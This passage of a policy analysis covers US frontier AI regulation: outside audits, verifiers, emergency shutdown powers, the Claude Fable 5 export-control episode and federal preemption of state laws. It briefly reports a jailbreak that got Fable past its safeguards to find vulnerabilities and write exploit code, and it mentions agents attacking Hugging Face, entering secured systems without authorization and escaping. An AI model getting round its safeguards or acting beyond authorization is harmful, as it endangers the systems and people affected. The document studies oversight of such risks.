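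Supporters expect these firms to adapt faster than an agency. A firm that invents a cheaper way to monitor AI agents can win customers from its rivals, so it has a reason to invest in new methods. It can also pay engineers market salaries and change a test without the public consultation that a new federal rule usually requires. Hadfield and Clark also think private regulators could work across many countries, with a licence from each. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have somewhat less freedom, because it could lose its licence for departing seriously from the plan the government had approved.

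Competition can also favour lenient verifiers. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with the highest rating later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on government to prevent this by checking results. Checking is feasible for fraudulent transactions, which happen every day, but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 1% chance. After five years, the strict verifier has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the lenient one a 95% chance. There is about a 95% chance that both records would be clean, in which case the government could not use them to tell which verifier was stricter.

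The government would therefore have to judge verifiers by their methods, which requires some of the technical skill that regulatory markets are supposed to make unnecessary. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't work in all circumstances.

### What Illinois and California enacted

Illinois's SB 315 requires only compliance audits. Under the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, these start on 1 January 2028, when large developers must first have a published framework. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, which covers the framework, reports on new models, summaries of internal risks and the accuracy of safety claims. The auditor could object if a framework left out one of the ten required subjects, but not just because it dealt with them badly. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, which makes companies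 disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

Much of the wording of Illinois's audit requirement matches the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, but Illinois promises the auditor only "materials" and doesn't mention staff or computer systems. An auditor who can read a company's monitoring policy but can't question the engineers may miss that nobody follows it. The state has a right only to a redacted copy of the audit report. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

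California passed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. SB 813 uses the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) for a much milder scheme than the federal version. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating auditors as IVOs, including their expertise and independence. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use an IVO to operate in California. A developer might still want one because, if it is sued over harm from its model, a court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive.

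An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write both minimum compliance standards and "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The advanced standards would have come closer to a test of adequacy. The final law has no commission and leaves each IVO to propose its own methods.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without joining a public register. Applicants must describe their services, qualifications and procedures, but don't have to pass an examination. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted rules on independence, which are more specific than Illinois's. Auditors can't review their own work or staff an audit with anyone who helped run the audited activity at the company within the previous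 12 months. They can't seek a job with the company during the audit, although the final law dropped an earlier ban on taking one for a year afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

### The Gujarat experiment

All these laws let the company choose its auditor. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat already required certain factories to hire private auditors, who measured air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's regulator.

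The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, and 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the economists made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies measured pollution again after a random 20% of audits. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

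Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The better audits also led plants to cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution readings vary). Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

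The economists introduced the changes together, so the main comparison can't show how much each one contributed. The AI laws adopt few of the changes.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Does anyone recheck the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed system | Random assignment | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Yes, for a random 20% of audits |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | The developer | No routine check |
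| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from licensed firms | Not specified, but probably the developer | The Under Secretary can order a repeat |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No routine check |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an IVO | The developer may pay | No routine check |

Illinois, SB 813 and the federal compliance audit forbid fees that depend on the result. A developer therefore can't pay a bonus for a favourable report, but it can still hire a different auditor next year. Losing a client could be particularly serious for an IVO. If six developers each hired one of three IVOs, the IVOs would average two clients each, and losing one could cost an IVO half its income.

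The Under Secretary's power to order a repeat assessment most closely matches Gujarat's rechecks. It would deter careless work more if the Under Secretary ordered repeats at random, because an IVO that expected one only after an accident could take the chance that none would happen. A central pool would also be easy to finance, since developers could pay in proportion to their revenue. But Congress would probably have to change the bill to allow random assignment, because the bill requires each developer to retain its own IVO.

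Copying Gujarat's whole system for AI audits still wouldn't guarantee the same results. A second technician can measure the same chimney and see whether the first one lied. But two honest teams could test the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous it is, so a bonus for accuracy would be hard to award. Rechecks would work better for compliance audits, where a second auditor can look up whether the company ran a test it had promised.

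### Finding enough auditors

Few people can do this work, and their main employers are the companies they would assess. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating a single incident. An IVO would have to examine a company's whole safety programme at least twice a year. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse because they exclude people who have just left a developer and know its systems best.

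The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards and no professional framework for judging an auditor's quality. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. The comparison partly supports Bennett's objection, since financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules that frontier AI lacks. But standards may develop slowly if nobody has to buy an audit. Illinois's 2028 start date gives auditors a fixed date and more than a year to prepare.

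The FRONTIER Act would delay the IVO requirement until a year after the government licenses the first IVO with the capacity to take on a client. Congress's Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. IVOs could hire specialist subcontractors, for example to test what a model knows about biological weapons, but would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

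However, the deadline for every very large developer would start running as soon as a single IVO was licensed. If no others were licensed, some developers might be unable to find a verifier in time, and the one firm would face none of the competition that supporters of regulatory markets count on. The government would also hesitate to revoke its licence for poor work, because that would leave nobody to do the assessments.

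## Powers to approve, restrict or stop a model

A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could report that a model is dangerous, but only the government could make the developer switch it off. A government can use an approval system, which keeps a model off the market until an official agrees to its release, or a power to stop, which lets the developer carry on until an official steps in. If officials are slow to act, the model stays off the market under an approval system but keeps running under a power to stop.

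### What governments can do now

China comes closest to approving models in advance. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. Officials also test the service themselves and can reject it, so what the law calls a filing works much like a licence. They had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

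The Chinese test has unusually specific requirements. A provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Most of the risks concern what a model says, starting with threats to state power, so a model that can break into a bank's computers might still pass if its answers are acceptable. The Measures also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they wouldn't cover an internal test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

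The European Union lets developers release a model without prior approval. Article 93 of the AI Act then allows the Commission to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is necessary and appropriate. All three measures concern the European market, so they give the Commission no clear power to stop a training run in Texas or the use of a model only by the developer's own staff.

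The United States has no statute written for approving, restricting or stopping AI models, and the testing scheme in Trump's June executive order is voluntary. When federal officials wanted to stop a model that month, they used export law.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both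 models for everyone.

A government order therefore caused the suspension, though the worldwide shutdown was Anthropic's way of complying with it. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix a flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic's public statements mention no such request.

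The flaw was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had used it to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Sacks spoke of a cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test on models that anyone can use.

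Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days in which the United States had in effect run a licensing system for one developer. Fable's users regained access the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

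OpenAI received a request instead of an order. It delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman said he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

### The doubtful law behind the order

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but an order covering every foreign national was unprecedented. The order also affected tools inside other businesses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access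 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their sales and coding tools for anything that sent requests to the two models.

Treating access to Fable as an export is legally difficult because users receive the model's answers, not the model. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and that it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce might reply that access leaks the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the deemed export rules already exempt the machine-readable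 form of software, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the original code. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, although the order applied equally to Canadians.

Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government's position. He thinks export law clearly applies to a model's weights and arguably applies to dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. He doubts it covers all remote use, and notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend it to remote access.

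No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, which had sued over the order on 23 June, dropped its case once access returned, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce still claims the power. Jeffrey Kessler, head of its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not needed a review by other departments. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order, S&P Global (2026) reports. Developers therefore have reason to fear a binding letter if they decline a voluntary review.

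Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to issue only one-off private orders. That should concern advocates of light-touch regulation, because the lack of a statute left Anthropic facing a secret order with no published test and no hearing.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act sets out a fixed procedure for the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power. The Secretary could use the power only when a catastrophic risk is imminent, which Lori Trahan's office defines as present or impending. An order could halt a model's development, release and internal use entirely, or restrict them by, for example, excluding certain users or requiring a particular safeguard.

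The process may start with a verifier's 72-hour referral, but the Secretary can also act without one, which matters because only the very largest developers must hire a verifier. The Secretary may issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate to allow this. The timetable below follows the Office of Rep. Trahan's copy of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) and assumes both sides use all the time allowed.

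| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy by now |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, 30 days after the request |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |

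At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order also needs a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on the facts at that time, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed or the developer has met the order's conditions, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

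A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Until there is a final order, courts can review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order run for 45 days and then took no further action, ordinary court review might never happen. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without a judge considering the evidence.

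The bill's definitions would have helped Anthropic more than its provisions for court review. The risk that a model helps somebody build a cyber weapon counts as catastrophic only if the help is "not otherwise publicly available", so Anthropic's claim that older public models could do the same thing would have been central to the case. The Secretary would also have needed evidence of a material risk of harm above the bill's thresholds for casualties or damage.

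Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials issued such an order any other way, the developer could sue to block it. But officials might avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as military intelligence, which the Commerce Department cited in June.

An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who willfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years.

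*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. For example, the attack on Hugging Face would probably be reportable but did far less than $1 billion of damage. However, the Secretary could act before a disaster of that size by showing that the agents could soon cause one, which would require good technical evidence.

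It's unclear who would produce that evidence. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making a formal finding, but only if the department has published methods for one, so the Secretary can avoid the requirement by not publishing any. The Under Secretary's staff would also be busy. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, lists the rules and reporting systems they would have to set up within 180 days.

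### Licences, charters and bans

Some proposals go further and would require permission before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. The bill does not set a standard that the model must meet in testing.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants to license AI companies as well as their products. Under her National AI Charter Act, Congress would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could directly order an emergency shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's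 *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework that hasn't been introduced as a bill, and that it doesn't define "AI company".

Much of the charter has little to do with dangerous models. It would bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, and require them to give a union representative a seat on the board. These conditions may be good policy, but they would give more companies a reason to fight the bill, including some that might accept safety testing. Congress would also have to vote on individual companies, which seems a poor way to judge technical risk.

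Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower than the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring report that it would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Because the Secretary would have to wait until a system causes an incident, the bill gives less power to prevent one than the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce.

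Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence could cover too much or too little. One criterion is the ability to get into secured systems without authorization, which OpenAI's agents showed in July. The ban could cover existing models if meeting any one criterion were enough, but it might cover none if a system had to meet them all. Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans a separate bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. The bill would prohibit these models until a series of federal safeguards was in place, and would allow criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems.

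AP reports that the campaign group Irreplaceable has modelled its call for a halt to frontier development on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together, and each could use satellites to count the other's missile silos. Nobody can yet count training runs as reliably. An American halt without a similar agreement would stop the leading developers but not foreign ones.

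### What approval needs in order to work

Former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan endorsed Jayapal's framework by comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which have long had to meet public terms before doing business. Approval works in fields like these because officials know what they are approving, how to test it and what result is good enough.

| | What officials approve | How they test it | Benchmark for safety |
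|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | One drug, for a stated use | Trials that compare patients who take it with patients who don't | Benefits outweigh risks for those patients |
| Airliners | One design, down to its parts | Engineering analysis and test flights | A catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours |
| Nuclear power | A reactor design at a given site | Engineering analysis and failure records for components | Core damage less than about once in 10,000 years of operation |
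| Frontier models | Weights, plus safeguards and tools that keep changing | Many tests, none universally accepted | No agreed figure |

A model's weights are as precisely defined as any drug, but its behaviour also depends on the software around it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, yet Anthropic considered only one of them fit for the public. Officials would therefore have to approve the model together with its safeguards, and decide which later changes need a new approval. Aviation regulators do this for modified aircraft, but AI developers change their safeguards far more often than manufacturers redesign aircraft.

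The second condition is harder to meet. In June, the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a jailbreak mattered. Anthropic admits that the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Such a scale would have given both sides shared criteria in June, but companies that sell models helped to write this one and would gain from a lenient version.

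Officials would also face the same problem as verifiers, since no test can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They could use a narrower standard, such as whether a model gives attackers more help than models already on sale. Anthropic's defence of Fable relied on roughly this comparison. But this standard would allow a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, to add up to a large increase in danger. China avoids the problem by measuring the share of acceptable answers, which is much easier.

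Older regulators also started without good measures, so this argument against licensing isn't conclusive. American officials began licensing commercial reactors in the 1950s, two decades before engineers produced the first full estimate of the chance of a reactor accident. They relied on thick containment buildings and distance from cities. AI regulators might similarly require strong network isolation and constant monitoring for every powerful model, without trying to calculate the risk of each. They could also limit licensing to hacking risks at first, because tests for those are more advanced, and leave other dangers to disclosure and audits.

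### Objections to strict powers

Requiring approval before release could delay a model by months or years. American drug regulators aim to review most new medicines in about ten months. At that pace, Fable 5 would have reached the public around April 2027, when newer models would probably have overtaken it. The NuScale small reactor took about six years to go from application to certification. Delay can also reduce safety, because organisations that use models such as Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws would have to wait too. A law could limit the delay by letting the developer proceed after a short deadline, but the deadline is useful only if officials have enough staff to finish the tests. The voluntary American scheme already allows up to 30 days for early government access.

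Regulators who lack expertise tend to borrow it from the companies they supervise, which can lead to regulatory capture. American aviation officials let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Regulators in China and Europe grounded the plane before the Americans did. This suggests that one remedy is to let several governments each stop an AI model, so that a company would have to win over all of them.

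**Political misuse.** Rozenshtein recounts that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. But Kessler told Congress that the order was based on a risk evaluation, and the request to OpenAI suggests that officials weren't worried only about Anthropic. This evidence doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, and Anthropic couldn't easily show that it was, because the government didn't publish its reasons.

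The FRONTIER Act makes misuse of these powers harder by requiring evidence and written reasons, but it gives the final decision to a cabinet secretary. A secretary with a grudge could still stop a rival's product for six weeks before any court looked at the facts. Congress could allow judges to review provisional orders within days, though a court might then let a dangerous model back online too soon.

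**Moving abroad.** A strict law may encourage developers to train their models in another country. Moving is expensive, because they need huge data centres and a reliable supply of advanced chips, and they must still follow the rules that apply wherever they sell their models. Customers can switch much more easily. When Anthropic shut Fable down, a company in Paris or São Paulo could switch the same day to a non-American model such as Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that, according to Anthropic, could find the same vulnerabilities that had alarmed the US government.

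## Whether federal law should override state law

Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. If it preempted California's rules, a developer that finds them too strict wouldn't have to move abroad to escape them. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws and Congress has passed none, so how strictly the United States regulates frontier models depends largely on whether Congress preempts the state laws. If Congress removed the state rules without replacing them, only general law would remain. If it replaced them with a federal rule that no state could exceed, that rule would set the level of strictness nationwide until Congress passed another.

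### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Suppose a state requires frontier developers to report any loss of control of a model within 24 hours, and Congress then passes a law giving them 72 hours.

Congress could say explicitly in its law that no state may require such reports. This is called express preemption, and it would end the 24-hour rule. Disputes about express preemption are mostly about which state laws the wording covers.

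If Congress wrote nothing about state law, a court could still find field preemption, meaning that federal law covers a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. The 24-hour rule would then be invalid even though developers could easily obey both laws. Nuclear reactor safety is such a field. But in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new reactors for economic reasons, so a state can sometimes keep a rule that has a different purpose.

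Conflict preemption removes a state rule only if a company can't obey both state and federal law, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Suppose a state required developers to report incidents within 24 hours and federal law allowed 72. A developer could meet both deadlines by reporting within 24 hours, so the state rule would probably survive. It would be more likely to be preempted if Congress had chosen 72 hours deliberately, to let engineers contain an incident before reporting it.

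Congress can also choose whether to make the federal rule a floor or a ceiling. A floor would leave the 24-hour rule in place because it is stricter than the federal one, but would override a state rule that allowed 15 days. A ceiling would override both. The federal spam law of 2003 worked much like a ceiling. It overrode a California law that would have required advertisers to get people's consent before emailing them, and let advertisers keep sending emails until recipients asked them to stop.

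### Attempts to displace state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. If the House version had become law, none of the three frontier laws could have taken effect before 2035.

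Some opponents of the moratorium accept preemption if it comes with federal duties. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. But a summary from her office describes her own proposal to require large developers to manage catastrophic risk and to preempt state laws on the same subject.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national AI policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). States with such laws would lose the federal broadband money that isn't meant for building networks.

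*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) does not cancel any state law. A president can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law, but they still have to persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law. The order says that varying state laws make compliance harder for start-ups, which is a reason for Congress to act but not for a court to strike down a law. It also objects that some states regulate beyond their borders. That is a legal argument, but the Supreme Court weakened it in 2023 when it upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farms in other states.

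The White House's framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the framework light on protection. None of the framework's main goals directly concerned catastrophic risk, so a federal law that followed it closely and overrode state AI laws could have removed those on frontier AI without replacing them.

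The Great American AI Act, the draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, did offer a replacement. Its section 121 would have preempted, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft spared general laws, common-law remedies such as negligence, and laws on how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

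Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn existing minimum requirements into a federal maximum. He was right about incident reports, since developers would have had 15 days to report most incidents, whereas New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours. On audits, the draft was stricter than any state because it would have required every large developer to have a licensed verifier judge whether its safeguards were adequate. However, Roll Call reports that the federal body in charge of those verifiers would also have lost its powers after three years. Unless Congress renewed them, federal oversight would have ended just as the states regained their authority.

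In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the three-year freeze to challenge other state measures in court. The line between development and use does make such suits possible. A state could describe a ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm as a rule about use, and the developer could argue that the only way to comply is to train the model differently.

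On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The conflict is presumably the one alleged in Trump's order, which warned that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company that had to falsify its results might be unable to obey both laws. But Colorado could reply that a company can avoid discriminating without lying. A policy statement also gives only the agency's reading of the law, and judges can read it differently.

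### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their approach to preemption in July. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. California's AB 2013, which the June draft would have preempted, would apparently survive, because its summaries of training data have little to do with catastrophic risk.

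Section 9 would reach fewer state laws than the June draft, but it has no expiry date, so it could displace those laws permanently. Its wording leaves several questions for the courts.

The word "new" could mean duties beyond those in the federal law, which is evidently what the sponsors intended. It could also mean duties that a state adopts after the federal law passes, in which case the three existing laws would stand. A developer could answer that section 9 stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and that the ban on enforcement would have little effect if every existing law were exempt.

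Section 9 also covers more companies than the federal duties that would replace state law. The bill's reporting duty applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But in the Office of Rep. Trahan's copy of the text, the ban on state reporting rules covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model, and it protects anyone who builds one. If a company trained a model with half that much computing power and an agent running on it escaped, the bill wouldn't require a report, and no state could require one through a law aimed at AI developers. General data breach laws might still require the company to notify people whose data the agent took.

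Read literally, section 9 might also let a state ban unreasonably dangerous releases, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban regulates conduct and isn't obviously a rule about disclosure, auditing or incident reports. The same state would be unable to require a safety report, which is a much milder rule. A court could avoid this odd result by finding that the ban conflicts with the federal scheme. Blackburn's proposal would avoid it by preempting state rules on managing catastrophic risk in general.

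States would keep a role in enforcement, since their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for the bill's civil penalties. But under the section on verifiers, a state couldn't start a case while the US attorney general was suing the same developer over the same violation, and a case it had already started would have to wait.

Trahan's outline of 19 November would make section 9 a floor, overriding only those state laws that are less protective than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe.

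A federal floor needs a way to decide which law is more protective. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeated violation, but it requires a report of a loss of control only if somebody is hurt. The July bill doesn't require an injury, and its penalties grow daily. A judge comparing the two laws as a whole might keep or discard all of New York's, while one comparing them clause by clause might keep only parts of it. Federal medical privacy rules, which also let stricter state laws stand, define what makes a state law "more stringent". Trahan could do the same in the full text of her revision.

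None of these measures displaces a state law today.

| Measure | Federal safety duties in place of state law | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | None | None, because the Senate removed it |
| Executive Order 14365 | None | Binds federal agencies but not states |
| White House framework | None on catastrophic risk | None, because it is advice to Congress |
| June draft | Disclosure, incident reports and licensed verifiers | None, because it was only a draft |
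| FTC policy statement | None | None as a proposal, and a final version wouldn't bind courts |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Disclosure, audits and incident reports | None unless Congress passes the bill |
| Trahan's outline | Similar duties, as a minimum | None, because it isn't yet a bill |

### Pressure without a statute

The administration has still influenced state law. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which used the same 10²⁶ threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors might use, a child protection plan. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued over retaliation.

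On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, and bills fail for many reasons, but a Republican legislature had an obvious reason to listen to a Republican president. Republican voters seem to have minded the bill less, since Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

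Colorado rewrote its AI Act while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over it. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC said it dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The suits probably added to the pressure for a rewrite, but Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had postponed it in 2025. The case is therefore weak evidence that the task force can defeat state laws in court, but better evidence that a state may prefer changing a law to spending years defending it.

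### The case for one national rule

Matt Schruers heads CCIA, the trade association behind the $600 billion estimate. He told a panel in Washington on 1 December that states could adopt different definitions of AI products, leaving developers unsure which rules applied to them. Keith reports that he also pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. If two states' laws contradict each other in this way, Congress would have to write a rule of its own, because ordinary conflict preemption deals only with clashes between state and federal law.

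The frontier laws show little of this problem so far because they share a template. Schruers's other main argument, that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most, applies poorly to these laws because their heaviest duties fall only on large developers. It applies better to broader laws, such as Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed this year after CCIA asked him to veto it. But section 9 would leave many broad laws in place, so it would do little for the small businesses Schruers wants to help.

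A better argument for a national rule is that developers sell the same model everywhere. If they all follow the strictest state's law, that state's legislators in effect govern people who never voted for them. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and states may never see the classified information that federal agencies hold about weapons and foreign hackers. These are strong reasons for a federal law, but they don't show that it should be weaker than the state laws it replaces.

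### The case for the states

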